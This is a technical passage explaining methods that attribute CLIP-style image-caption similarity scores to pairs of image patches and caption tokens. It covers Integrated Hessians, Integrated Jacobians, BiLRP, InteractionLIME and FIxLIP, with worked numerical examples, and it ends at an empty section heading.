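The second derivative measures how the model's sensitivity to one feature changes with the other. The values of Γ sum to f(x) − f(r), and row i sums to the first-order attribution of feature i. Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal value Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i, the part of its attribution that remains after subtracting its interactions with all other features.

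Integrated Hessians can distinguish cases that integrated gradients cannot. For a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both are on as when both are off, but Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction when both are on. It also scales better than masking. Janizek and colleagues estimated that for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even a sampled version of an older masking-based index would take about 1,000 hours. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation before computing the scores.

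However, the diagonal values are not pure main effects. Baniecki and colleagues, who developed meta-attributions partly to avoid this problem, illustrate it with the function

f = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

with a reference of zero for both features. Let I stand for x₁·x₂². Neither feature can produce I alone, since it is zero whenever either of them is zero. Yet Integrated Hessians assigns I/9 to x₁ alone and 4I/9 to x₂ alone, leaving only 4I/9 for the pair.

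These fractions come from applying integrated gradients twice. The first application divides I in proportion to the exponents, giving one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The second divides each of these shares in the same proportion. The third belonging to x₁ becomes 1/9 for x₁ and 2/9 for x₂, while the two thirds belonging to x₂ become 2/9 for x₁ and 4/9 for x₂. Only the two shares of 2/9 count as interaction. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, I is 9 and f is 10, and the methods divide f as follows:

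| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius, Shapley-Taylor, faithful indices | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All three rows add up to 10, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. Setting x₁ to zero leaves an output of 0, so x₂ contributes nothing by itself, but a user would conclude from the last row that it contributes 4. This error is called leakage, and it means that part of an interaction ends up in the scores of single features. It comes from applying an attribution method to its own output, since the Shapley value also leaks when applied twice.

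To correct Integrated Hessians, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that takes the effects of single features and pairs from the Möbius transform and uses derivatives only to divide the effects of larger groups. Dual encoders allow a simpler solution for cross-modal pairs, because the mixed difference between image and caption contains no effects of either input alone. A method that divides only this difference among token-patch pairs can't assign any of it to single features, but it still has to divide the effect of a phrase like "hot dog" between the two words.

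### Choosing between the definitions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best method, because different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different methods. Which method to use depends on what the scores are for.

The Möbius value of a word-patch pair measures what the two do together when nothing else is present. Shapley-Taylor also scores each single feature in isolation, and its scores add up to the total, but its pair scores absorb all larger interactions. The faithful indices are the natural choice for predicting how CLIP's score changes when parts of the image or caption are removed, because they minimise the error in that prediction. The Shapley version of these indices reproduces the full score, while the Banzhaf version fits better on average over all masks.

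Derivative-based methods take into account how steeply the output grows with each feature, which masking does not measure. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both inputs at 2, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the integrated gradients split more equitable. But both features are equally necessary, since removing either one reduces the output to zero. The equal split is therefore easier to defend when the question is which words and patches are necessary for the score.

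### Second-order effects of neurons

"Second-order" has a different meaning in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), which studies neurons, the single units in the layers between the image encoder's attention layers. There, the order is the number of steps on the path from a neuron to the image vector. A first-order effect goes straight to the image vector, and a second-order effect passes through one later attention layer first.

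A neuron's second-order effect is what it adds to the image vector through later attention heads. The calculation multiplies the neuron's activation at each patch by the weight that a later head gives to that patch, then applies the head's matrix and the final projection. Adding up the results over all patches, heads and later layers gives a vector in the space that images and captions share.

The researchers measured second-order effects because the alternatives revealed little. The direct effects of these neurons are almost the same for every image. Measuring a neuron's total effect by replacing its activation with an average also works poorly, because other parts of the network compensate. In ViT-B/32, replacing all the activations in layer 9 this way left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while averaging only their second-order effects reduced it to 29.6%.

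Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images and pointed in roughly one direction. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe a neuron with a few texts whose vectors combine to give that direction. Many neurons represented unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and they used these overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassifies.

Gandelsman and colleagues' method explains the image vector, which is the same whatever the caption, in terms of neurons rather than pairs of inputs such as a word and a patch. They also make heatmaps for a class name by averaging the activations of relevant neurons, but these are ordinary first-order maps. The method could help explain why CLIP confuses two concepts, whereas pair attribution shows which word and region contributed to a particular score.

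## Pair attributions from gradients: Integrated Jacobians

Integrated Jacobians divides the mixed difference between an image and a caption among all pairs of patches and tokens. It extends integrated gradients to models with two inputs. Moeller and colleagues first described the method for CLIP in 2024 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Other papers call it exCLIP or XCLIP. The method works on any differentiable dual encoder without retraining.

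### The derivation

Write g for the image encoder and h for the text encoder. The image a and the caption b are lists of numbers, with a_i and b_j as single entries. Tokens are not numbers themselves, so for the caption these are the entries of the vectors that represent the tokens inside the encoder. The score is a dot product over the coordinates k of the shared space:

f(a, b) = Σ_k g_k(a) h_k(b)

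If g and h include the normalisation, f is the cosine. The derivation has seven steps.

1. Take the mixed difference and group its terms by caption:

   [f(a, b) − f(r_a, b)] − [f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b)]

   As before, r_a is the reference image and r_b the reference text. In the dog example, the brackets are 9 and 3.

2. Turn the differences into integrals. The brackets are the values of one function, f(a, y) − f(r_a, y), at y = b and y = r_b. The difference between two values of a function is the integral of its derivative along a path between the two points. Applying this rule to the caption and then to the image gives

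   Σ_ij ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂x_i∂y_j dx_i dy_j

   where x runs from r_a to a, and y from r_b to b.

3. Substitute the dot product. The image encoder doesn't depend on y and the text encoder doesn't depend on x, so the second derivative becomes a sum of products of first derivatives:

   ∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j = Σ_k ∂g_k(x)/∂x_i · ∂h_k(y)/∂y_j

4. Separate the integrals. Each factor depends on only one of the two variables, so the double integral splits into two line integrals:

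   Σ_ijk [∫ ∂g_k(x)/∂x_i dx_i] [∫ ∂h_k(y)/∂y_j dy_j]

5. Choose straight paths. For the image, set x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α running from 0 to 1. Then dx_i = (a − r_a)_i dα, and the constant factor (a − r_a)_i moves outside the integral. What remains is

   (J_a)_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k(x(α))/∂x_i dα

A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so J_a is an integrated Jacobian. The caption has its own integrated Jacobian, J_b, with a separate path variable β.

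6. Collect the factors for each pair of entries:

   A_ij = (a − r_a)_i · [Σ_k (J_a)_ki (J_b)_kj] · (b − r_b)_j

7. Drop the three terms that contain a reference input, which leaves f(a, b) ≈ Σ_ij A_ij.

The first six steps are exact, so the entries of A add up to the mixed difference however complicated the two encoders are. The straight path is a choice that adds no approximation. Another path would give the same total but could divide it differently among the pairs.

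The method makes two approximations. The first replaces each integral with an average over a finite number of points, and its error shrinks as the number of points grows. The second is step 7, which assumes that a black image or a padding caption always scores close to zero. Using more points doesn't reduce this error. In the dog example, the attributions would add up to the mixed difference of 6, not to the score of 28. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions only approximate the score. A reader who treats A as a division of the mixed difference doesn't need step 7.

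### Two small examples

Suppose an image has just two input numbers, 2 for the dog region and 1 for the ball region. The caption also has two, 1 for "dog" and 1 for "ball", and all references are zero. Both encoders are linear:

g(a) = (0.3a₁ − 0.2a₂, 0.4a₂) and h(b) = (b₁, b₂)

The image vector is (0.4, 0.4), the caption vector is (1, 1), and the plain dot product is 0.8. The derivatives of a linear function are constant, so the integrated Jacobians are simply the coefficients. The dog region and "dog" get 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The full table is:

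| | "dog" | "ball" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ball region | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The four entries add up to the score itself, because the references have zero vectors and step 7 drops nothing. A saliency map would show only the totals on the right, so the ball region would get a weak positive value and readers would not see that it lowers the match with "dog".

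Nonlinear encoders need more than one point on the path. If an encoder has a single output, x², moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The derivative is 2x, and its average over the points 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 is (N + 1)/N, which is 2 with one step, 1.5 with two and 1.02 with 50. Using the midpoint of each interval would give exactly 1 here because the derivative is a straight line, but it isn't exact for functions in general. Errors in the two encoders also multiply. If both square their inputs, the pair attribution is 4 with one step and about 1.04 with 50.

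Using separate paths avoids the leakage that Integrated Hessians produced for the function x₁ + x₁·x₂². Let x₁ come from the image and x₂ from the caption, with image vector (x₁, x₁) and caption vector (1, x₂²). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the score is 10. With x₂ at zero, the score is 1, which the mixed difference subtracts to leave a joint effect of 9. Both image derivatives are 1. The caption derivatives, averaged along the path, are 0 for the first coordinate and 3 for the second. The pair's attribution is therefore 1 × (1 × 0 + 1 × 3) × 3 = 9, which is the whole joint effect.

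Integrated Hessians, which moves both inputs together along one line, gave the same pair an attribution of only 4. Integrated Jacobians moves the image and the caption independently, so its two integrals cover every combination of partly restored image and caption.

The separation holds only between the image and the caption, not within either one. If a text encoder outputs y₁·y₂ for "hot" and "dog", the straight path still splits their joint effect equally between the two words.

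### From single numbers to patches and words

A vision transformer represents each patch as a vector. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches with 768 numbers each, and its text encoder uses 512 numbers per token, so A would have more than 460 million entries for a six-token caption. Summing the entries for each patch-token pair leaves 196 × 6 values. Moeller and colleagues arrange these as a tensor (a table with more than two dimensions) of height × width × tokens, here 14 × 14 × 6.

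A program can compute the pair attributions without building the large table. For each patch p, it multiplies the patch's 768 differences from the reference by their averaged derivatives and adds up the results, which gives one vector u_p in the shared space. The same calculation gives a vector w_t for each token t, and the attribution of the pair (p, t) is the dot product u_p · w_t.

The patch vectors add up to the difference between the photograph's vector and the black image's vector, and the token vectors add up in the same way. Integrated Jacobians therefore has the form of the simplified encoder from the discussion of saliency maps, where every region and every word had its own vector. Unlike the fixed vectors in that encoder, these depend on everything else in the same image or caption, but not on the other input. The owner of an image collection could therefore calculate the patch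 vectors once and reuse them for any number of captions.

To see what a phrase matched in the image, a user adds up the tensor slices for its tokens. For "red ball", the sum of two 14 × 14 slices gives a heatmap over the image. To see which words an image region matched, a user draws a box around the region and adds up the values for the patches inside to get one number per token. A negative value means that the patch and the token together lowered the score.

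The heatmap for a phrase is an ordinary integrated-gradients map in which the phrase's summed token vectors replace the caption vector. For the word "ball", Integrated Jacobians uses the share of the full caption's vector that it assigns to "ball". This share depends on the surrounding words, unlike the vector for the one-word caption "ball". The heatmaps for all tokens add up to the integrated-gradients map for the caption minus the map for the padding text.

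### Layer, steps and cost

The numbers a_i can be hidden activations instead of pixels. In their experiments, Moeller and colleagues attribute by default to the second-last hidden representation, the vectors shortly before the end of each encoder. They run the photograph and the black image through the earlier layers, draw a straight line between the two sets of hidden vectors, and differentiate only the remaining layers. They do the same for the text encoder.

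The formulas stay the same, with hidden vectors in place of a and r_a. The total doesn't change either, because the input to the remaining layers still goes from the reference's hidden vectors to the photograph's. Only the division among positions changes. By this depth, a patch's vector already contains information from other patches. The class token and the caption's closing marker also receive shares of the total at this layer, but a map of patches and words omits them, so the displayed values need not add up to the full mixed difference.

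Computing attributions at the last layer's output would not work for OpenAI's vision transformers, because their image vector depends only on the final state of the class token. The derivatives with respect to the final patch vectors are all zero, so every patch would get an attribution of zero.

Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps. The best evidence on how many steps a transformer needs comes from an earlier text-only version of the method. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, compared the sum of the attributions with the score for several sentence encoders. (Möller and Moeller are two spellings of the same author's name.) The results for one of them, built on a model called MPNet, varied greatly with depth:

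| Layer | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Shallower layers | 2,500 | not yet converging |

In an equally deep model built on RoBERTa, even attributions to the input were off by only about 0.01 with 2,500 steps. The number of steps therefore has to be checked for each model. The check is easy because the attributions over all positions should add up to the mixed difference, which takes only four scores to calculate.

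Möller and colleagues say the method needs N/B forward and backward passes through each encoder, for N steps in batches of B. This counts the whole Jacobian as one backward pass. In standard automatic differentiation, one backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output number, so a 512-dimensional vector needs 512 of them at every step. With 50 steps, that makes 25,600 gradient calculations per encoder, although a graphics processor can run many in parallel and each covers only the last layers. For a single phrase, 50 gradient calculations are enough on the image side, because once the phrase's vector is known, its dot product with the image vector is a single number.

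The code is available as lucasmllr's *exCLIP*, a Python package with wrappers for OpenAI and OpenCLIP models. Its main function takes an image and a caption and returns the attributions for all token-patch pairs. Its included example has a caption about a white husky and a black dog in a snowy forest, and the user can select either animal's phrase to see its heatmap. On PyPI's *exCLIP* page, red marks positive values and blue marks negative ones. Supporting another architecture requires one more hook, a small function that intercepts the hidden vectors during a forward pass.

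*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* shows why others have adopted Integrated Jacobians. Predicting where in a picture a person will look requires scores for individual regions, which a single cosine doesn't provide. The researchers used Integrated Jacobians to get these scores without changing the models.

### BiLRP

The idea of dividing a similarity score among pairs of features predates its use on CLIP. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced BiLRP for models that run two images through the same network and take the dot product of the outputs. They start from the linear case, where the score splits into pairs as in the dog-and-ball table. For nonlinear networks, the simplest extension is a baseline they call Hessian × Product, which multiplies the second derivative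 for each pair by the two input values.

The baseline is exact for positively homogeneous networks, where doubling the input doubles the output, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Their derivatives are constant along a straight line from zero to the input, so averaging over 50 points gives the same result as using one. For these networks and zero references, Integrated Jacobians and Hessian × Product produce identical tables. CLIP's transformers are not homogeneous, because of their softmax attention and normalisation layers, so the integral makes a difference for CLIP.

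Eberle and colleagues were instead concerned that derivatives in deep networks can change erratically between nearby inputs, which makes Hessian × Product explanations noisy. BiLRP therefore replaces derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of an output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, LRP divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A parameter γ gives extra weight to positive connections.

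For example, suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, so its value is 2. With γ = 0, LRP passes back 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the contributions become 6 and −1. Dividing the relevance of 2 in that proportion gives 2.4 and −0.4. The total is still 2, but large values of opposite sign build up less easily from layer to layer.

Tracking every pair of units through every layer would be far too expensive. Eberle and colleagues proved that the calculation factorises. It is enough to run LRP once for each of the h output coordinates on each image, which makes 2h runs, and to combine the results at the end:

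BiLRP_ij = Σ_m LRP_i(φ_m, x) · LRP_j(φ_m, x′)

Here φ_m is output coordinate m of the network, and x and x′ are the two images. The matrix A has the same form, with averaged derivatives times input differences in place of the LRP values. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes both methods as products of two Jacobian-like matrices, which each method obtains differently.

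For ReLU networks with zero biases, BiLRP's values add up to the score. With γ = 0, they equal those of Hessian × Product. To find out which γ works best, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function with a known division into pairs and trained a network to reproduce it exactly. Values of γ above zero gave better explanations than the baseline. They then used BiLRP to check a model that compares scanned astronomical tables from historical documents. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later applied BiLRP to image models trained without labels and drew the result as weighted lines between the features of two images.

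The choice between the two methods is partly a matter of convenience. BiLRP doesn't need many steps, but someone has to choose or derive a propagation rule for each type of layer. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) object to this in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* and list attention among the layers that needed new rules. Integrated Jacobians needs only derivatives, which standard software calculates for any of these layers.

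### From sentences to captions

Möller and colleagues developed integrated Jacobians for Siamese encoders, which use the same network for both inputs. Their models compared two sentences. Their derivation matches the one above up to step 6, but they wanted the attributions to add up exactly to the model's score, which requires the reference terms to be zero.

They achieved this by changing the model. They subtracted the vector of a padding sequence from every sentence vector, so that the reference got the zero vector and scored zero with everything. They also had to replace the cosine with a dot product, since a zero vector cannot be normalised. These changes alter the scores, so the models needed fine-tuning.

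The adjustment lowered accuracy, which Möller and colleagues measured as the rank correlation between the models' scores and human similarity ratings. With the cosine, their best adjusted model reached 85.9, against 87.6 for the standard version. They call this drop modest. But the exact attributions explain the dot product, and with the dot product the adjusted model reached only 82.6.

In the sentence experiments, 38% of all token pairs at layer 11 of the MPNet model had negative attributions. In one example, the word "poorly" contributed negatively because it reversed the meaning of its sentence. At the output layer, 95% of attributions were positive and this negative contribution disappeared, so the choice of layer can hide a mismatch in a pair table.

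A few strong pairs also did not explain a score reliably. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the deviation below 5 points. A figure that highlights only the strongest pairs can leave out most of the positive and negative contributions that cancel each other.

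They described the attributions as "provably correct" because their sum equals the score. As with integrated gradients, the proof doesn't show that the straight path divides the score correctly among the pairs.

In 2024 the same researchers published *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, in which they accepted approximate attributions to avoid modifying the model. The code for both text methods is on GitHub. The CLIP version extends this approach to two different encoders. It differs little mathematically from the 2023 method. Subtracting the reference vectors and taking the dot product gives the mixed difference in its factorised form. Möller and colleagues retrained the model in 2023 so that this quantity became its score, but for CLIP they leave the model unchanged and use the quantity as a substitute for its score.

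### Interaction-CAM: a single step

A much cheaper method uses one point on the path instead of 50. Moeller and colleagues show that with one step and zero references, the formula for A reduces to

a_i · [Σ_k ∂g_k/∂a_i · ∂h_k/∂b_j] · b_j

with all derivatives taken at the actual image and caption. This is the two-input version of gradient times input. They treat it as equivalent to Interaction-CAM, a method by Sammani and colleagues, and use it under that name as a baseline.

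Sammani and colleagues designed the original Interaction-CAM for models that compare two images, and it produces one map for each image. They started from Grad-CAM, which multiplies a layer's activations by the gradients of the score. Grad-CAM has no term that combines the two images when it is applied to each one separately, so they added terms for joint activations and for interactions between gradients. The one-step formula above is a reduced form of Interaction-CAM that gives a full table of pairs instead. Results for "Interaction-CAM" on CLIP refer to this reduced form.

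A single step has the same weakness as gradient times input, and in the x² example it doubles the true value. Moeller and colleagues call it the worst possible approximation to the integral. That criticism is fair for CLIP, but a single step is exact for the bias-free ReLU networks in the BiLRP work. The one-step formula also uses vectors of zeros as its reference. A black image doesn't produce such vectors at a hidden layer, so the formula measures contributions from a state that may not correspond to any image.

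### Multiplying patch and token vectors directly

The method that takes the least compute uses one run of each encoder and no derivatives. It projects the vectors that the encoders already produce for each patch and each token into the shared space, then takes the dot product of each patch-token pair. Moeller and colleagues call this baseline ITSM and attribute it to Sammani and colleagues.

For some models, these products would be an exact explanation. If an image vector is the plain average of three patch vectors and a caption vector is the plain average of two token vectors, their dot product is the sum of the six patch-token products, divided by six. Sammani and colleagues discuss an older method for image pairs, Similarity Decomposition, which relies on such average pooling. They note that it works only for models that compare the averaged vectors directly.

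ITSM describes the final patch vectors, which OpenAI's CLIP doesn't average or otherwise use to compute its score. Replacing them with random numbers would make the ITSM table meaningless without changing any CLIP score.

This also explains why the final patch vectors need not carry local meaning. The training loss depends on the class token, so the last layer's output at the patch positions does not affect it. A patch vector could keep a description of its own square or hold information about the whole image that earlier layers collected there. Training never required the final vector at the ball's position to match the word "ball", although the final patch vectors are not arbitrary, because the last layer applies the same weights at every position.

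Moeller and colleagues also test a variant, ITSM-hidden, that takes the products at the second-last representation. These vectors do affect the score, because the class token can still draw on them in the remaining layers. However, the variant skips those layers and applies the final projection directly, so it ignores how much each patch contributes to the class token. Integrated Jacobians starts from the same vectors but accounts for the remaining layers. It outperforms both variants and the one-step formula in Moeller and colleagues' localisation tests.

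Direct products can still be useful for building a new score. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to improve how CLIP handles attributes. In one of its examples, a photograph shows a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car, and CLIP scores "blue vintage car" higher than "green vintage car". The method calculates the cosine between every token and every patch, averages the K highest cosines for each token, and then averages over all tokens. The final score is a weighted combination of this local score, after some corrections, and CLIP's usual cosine.

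The corrections are necessary because the raw products often match an attribute to the wrong object. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", the token "red" can match the patches of the cylinder. CLIP's text encoder helps explain this error, since it can use the earlier words "yellow cylinder" when it computes the vector for "red", but not the later word "cube". Zhang and colleagues therefore add the vector for "cube" to the vector for "red". They also shift each object's vector towards its own attribute and away from the other attributes. To find the direction for "red", they take objects similar to a cube and measure how the text vector changes when they put "red" before each object's name.

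ABE-CLIP improved the matching of attributes to objects on several benchmarks without any training. This suggests that the final patch vectors contain usable local information, even though CLIP's own score ignores it. ABE-CLIP uses token-patch cosines to calculate its local score, so listing the K best patches for a word accurately describes how that score was produced. For an ordinary CLIP model, the same list shows which vectors are similar, but these can differ from what produced the score.

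## Pair attributions from masking: FIxLIP and related methods

Masking methods estimate pair attributions by hiding parts of the image and the caption and recording how the score changes. They only need to run the model on altered inputs, so they work without derivatives. Four runs are enough to calculate the mixed difference for one word and one patch. But 49 patches and six tokens have 2⁵⁵ combinations of visible and hidden features, so these methods score a random sample and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

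### InteractionLIME

InteractionLIME extends LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction of any model by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, adapted it to models with two inputs. Moeller and colleagues credit them with pioneering the attribution of caption-image interactions in CLIP. The method has four steps:

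1. Switch each patch and each token on or off at random.
2. Replace the patches that are off with the average colour of the image, and the tokens that are off with padding.
3. Record CLIP's score for the altered image and caption, and repeat with new random choices.
4. Fit a surrogate that predicts these scores from the on-off choices.

The replacement values in step 2 come from Moeller and colleagues, who wrote their own version because the original code isn't public. The surrogate is

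score ≈ c + Σ_ij W_ij zᵃ_i zᵇ_j

Here zᵃ_i is 1 if patch i is on and 0 if it is off, and zᵇ_j is defined the same way for token j. The weight W_ij contributes only when patch i and token j are both on, so W is a table of pair attributions.

This surrogate has no terms for single patches or tokens, which distorts the pair scores. Suppose a model gives these cosines for one patch and one word:

| | Word hidden | Word visible |
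|---|---|---|
| Patch hidden | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Patch visible | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The mixed difference is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.18. InteractionLIME's surrogate has to predict the same value, c, for the three cases in which something is hidden. If all four cases count equally, the best fit is c ≈ 0.107 and W ≈ 0.193. W exceeds the mixed difference by 0.013 because it includes some of the word's own effect. In a full image, a word that raised the score regardless of what the image showed would receive positive weights across many patches, and a user could mistake these for matches.

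Moeller and colleagues object that InteractionLIME's surrogate approximates CLIP around one input instead of explaining the original model, and that it requires extra optimisation and tuning. The same objections could apply to any surrogate, including FIxLIP's. In Moeller and colleagues' tests, InteractionLIME ranked tokens well but patches poorly.

### The FIxLIP game

Baniecki and colleagues presented FIxLIP at NeurIPS 2025. FIxLIP stands for faithful interaction explanations of language-image pre-training (LIP) models. It treats image patches and text tokens as players in a cooperative game. The value v(M) of a set M of patches and tokens is the model's score when everything outside M is hidden.

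FIxLIP hides a patch by setting its pixel values to zero after normalisation, the step that subtracts the average colour of the training data. It hides a token by changing the text encoder's attention mask so that no other token can attend to it. It leaves the padding and the markers before and after the caption in place and gives them no scores. Baniecki and colleagues also checked that caption length has little effect on the game's starting point, which is the score when every patch and token is hidden.

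The method explains the scaled score, in which the cosine similarity is multiplied by a learned constant. This constant is 100 for CLIP, about 117 for SigLIP and about 112 for SigLIP 2. An interaction of 0.18 in cosine similarity would therefore appear as about 18 for CLIP and 20 for SigLIP 2.

### The surrogate

FIxLIP fits the same kind of surrogate as the faithful indices, with a constant and a term for each visible feature and each visible pair:

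v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

In the example with one patch and one word, the four terms reproduce the four scores exactly:

- The constant e₀ is 0.10, the score with both hidden.
- The patch's own term is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.
- The word's own term is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02.
- The pair term is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0 − 0.02 = 0.18.

The pair term equals the mixed difference, since the word's own effect now has a term of its own.

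A real input with 49 patches and six tokens has 2⁵⁵ masks, but the surrogate has only 1 + 55 + 1,485 = 1,541 terms. It can't match the score of every mask, so the result depends on which masks the fit weights most.

### The weight p

FIxLIP minimises the squared error between v(M) and v̂(M), and gives a mask with |M| visible features out of n the weight

p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|)

Each mask's weight is the probability of drawing that mask if each feature stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. Each additional visible feature multiplies the weight by p/(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this factor is about 2.3, so lightly masked inputs count more than heavily masked ones. At p = 0.5 all masks count equally, and below 0.5 heavily masked inputs count more.

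Baniecki and colleagues introduced the weight because heavy masking produces inputs unlike CLIP's training data. An image missing most of its patches is unrecognisable, and a caption missing most of its words is ambiguous. They tested values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which all take the same amount of computation.

A higher p fits the surrogate to inputs that are closer to complete. With 55 features, an average of 38.5 stay visible at p = 0.7, compared with 27.5 at p = 0.5. Even at p = 0.7, the probability of drawing the complete image and caption is about three in a billion. The surrogate therefore describes how the model behaves when about 30% of the input is missing, and the user has to assume that the same interactions operate on the complete input.

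### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

With these weights, the best pair terms are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. A pair's score is its average mixed difference over random backgrounds in which each of the remaining features is visible with probability p. The faithful Banzhaf index is the special case p = 0.5.

The choice of p changes how FIxLIP describes effects that involve more than two features. In the earlier "hot dog" example, the score rises by c only when "hot", "dog" and a sausage patch are all visible. The mixed difference for "hot" and the patch is c when "dog" is visible and zero otherwise, so its average is pc. The full fit is:

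| p | Each pair | Each single feature | Predicted score, all hidden (true value 0) | Predicted score, all visible (true value c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30c | −0.09c | 0.03c | 0.66c |
| 0.5 | 0.50c | −0.25c | 0.13c | 0.88c |
| 0.7 | 0.70c | −0.49c | 0.34c | 0.97c |

Raising p brings the prediction for the complete input close to the truth but makes the prediction for the empty input worse. It also makes the single-feature terms more negative, so a caption word with a strongly negative term may not lower the score.

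Like the faithful Banzhaf index, the weighted version lacks completeness. FIxLIP can use faithful Shapley interactions instead, but Baniecki and colleagues prefer the weighted Banzhaf version because it lets users adjust p and has weights that make the calculation much faster.

### From pairs back to single features

Users can convert a FIxLIP explanation into an ordinary saliency map. When a feature becomes visible, the surrogate's prediction changes by the feature's own term plus its pair terms with whatever else is visible. Each other feature is visible with probability p, so the average change is

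eᵢ + p Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all other features j. Baniecki and colleagues prove that these first-order values are the weighted Banzhaf values of the surrogate. For the patch and word above:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 | 0 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126 |
| Word | 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.11 | 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.146 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.272 |

Revealing both features raises the model's score by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. At p = 0.5, each feature receives half of the interaction, so their values add up to this total. At p = 0.7, each receives 70% of the interaction, so the sum is too large. The values are still correct as averages, because the patch adds 0.18 when the word is visible, which happens 70% of the time, and nothing when it is hidden. But a user can't read the values as shares of the score. With interactions among three or more features, the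 sum can differ from the total even at p = 0.5.

The conversion can't be reversed, and the map alone doesn't reveal that this patch contributes nothing without the word.

### Scoring every masked image with every masked caption

The basic way to fit FIxLIP is to draw m masks, run both encoders on each masked input to get one score per run, and solve the resulting least-squares problem.

A dual encoder allows an approach that takes much less computation, because the vector of a masked image doesn't depend on the caption. Baniecki and colleagues draw one set of image masks and a separate set of caption masks, encode each masked input once, and compare every image vector with every caption vector. This cross-modal estimator gets m² scores from m masked images and m masked captions. For example, 1,000 of each give a million scores from 2,000 encoder runs, and comparing two vectors takes almost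 no time.

This works because FIxLIP hides each feature independently, so it can draw the image and caption masks separately. The Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible features, and Baniecki and colleagues don't know of a way to split them into separate distributions for images and captions, so they use the slower estimator for the Shapley version.

The million scores carry less information than a million independent ones, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimator of a surrogate's error is unbiased, and they bound its variance. Under these bounds, using 1,000 masks on each side is equivalent to having between 500 and one million independent scores. The low end applies if the surrogate's error depends mostly on the image mask, because comparing the same masked image with more captions then adds little. The proof concerns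 the estimated error of a given surrogate, so it doesn't directly show how accurate the fitted pair scores are.

By default, the method assigns more masks to the input with more features. In the main experiments, Baniecki and colleagues used a budget of 2²¹ scores, or about two million. For 49 patches and a 12-token caption, this means about 5,900 masked images and 355 masked captions. A six-token caption has only 64 possible masks, so the method uses all of them.

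On SigLIP 2 with 32-pixel patches, the cross-modal estimator made the model runs more than 20 times faster than the basic approach, but the whole procedure only about five times faster. The remaining time goes to drawing masks and solving the least-squares problem in unoptimised Python code. The Shapley version computed 2¹⁷ scores in a similar running time, one sixteenth as many. First-order methods take about a second per input, though some produce only an image map in that time.

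### When there are too many pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. ViT-B/16 splits an image into 196 patches, so with a 30-token caption there are 226 features and 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these link a patch to a token, while 435 link two tokens and 19,110, about three quarters, link two patches. Baniecki and colleagues use two shortcuts to reduce the number of terms.

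By default, the method calculates first-order values, which takes much less computation, and keeps only the features with the largest absolute values. Keeping 72 features leaves 2,556 pairs. Some of the 72 places are reserved for the caption, so in this example the method keeps ten tokens and 62 patches. This filter can discard the patches for which pair attribution is most useful, because it may drop a patch whose effects through different words cancel before the method calculates any of that patch's interactions.

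The other shortcut keeps all the features but fits only the 5,880 cross-modal pairs. Because FIxLIP hides features independently, leaving out the other pairs doesn't change the cross-modal scores in an exact fit. It changes only the constant and the single-feature terms, which absorb part of the omitted pairs' effects. With a limited sample, the omitted pairs still add noise to the fit. InteractionLIME has no single-feature terms, so its pair scores have to absorb the missing effects.

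### Reading a FIxLIP explanation

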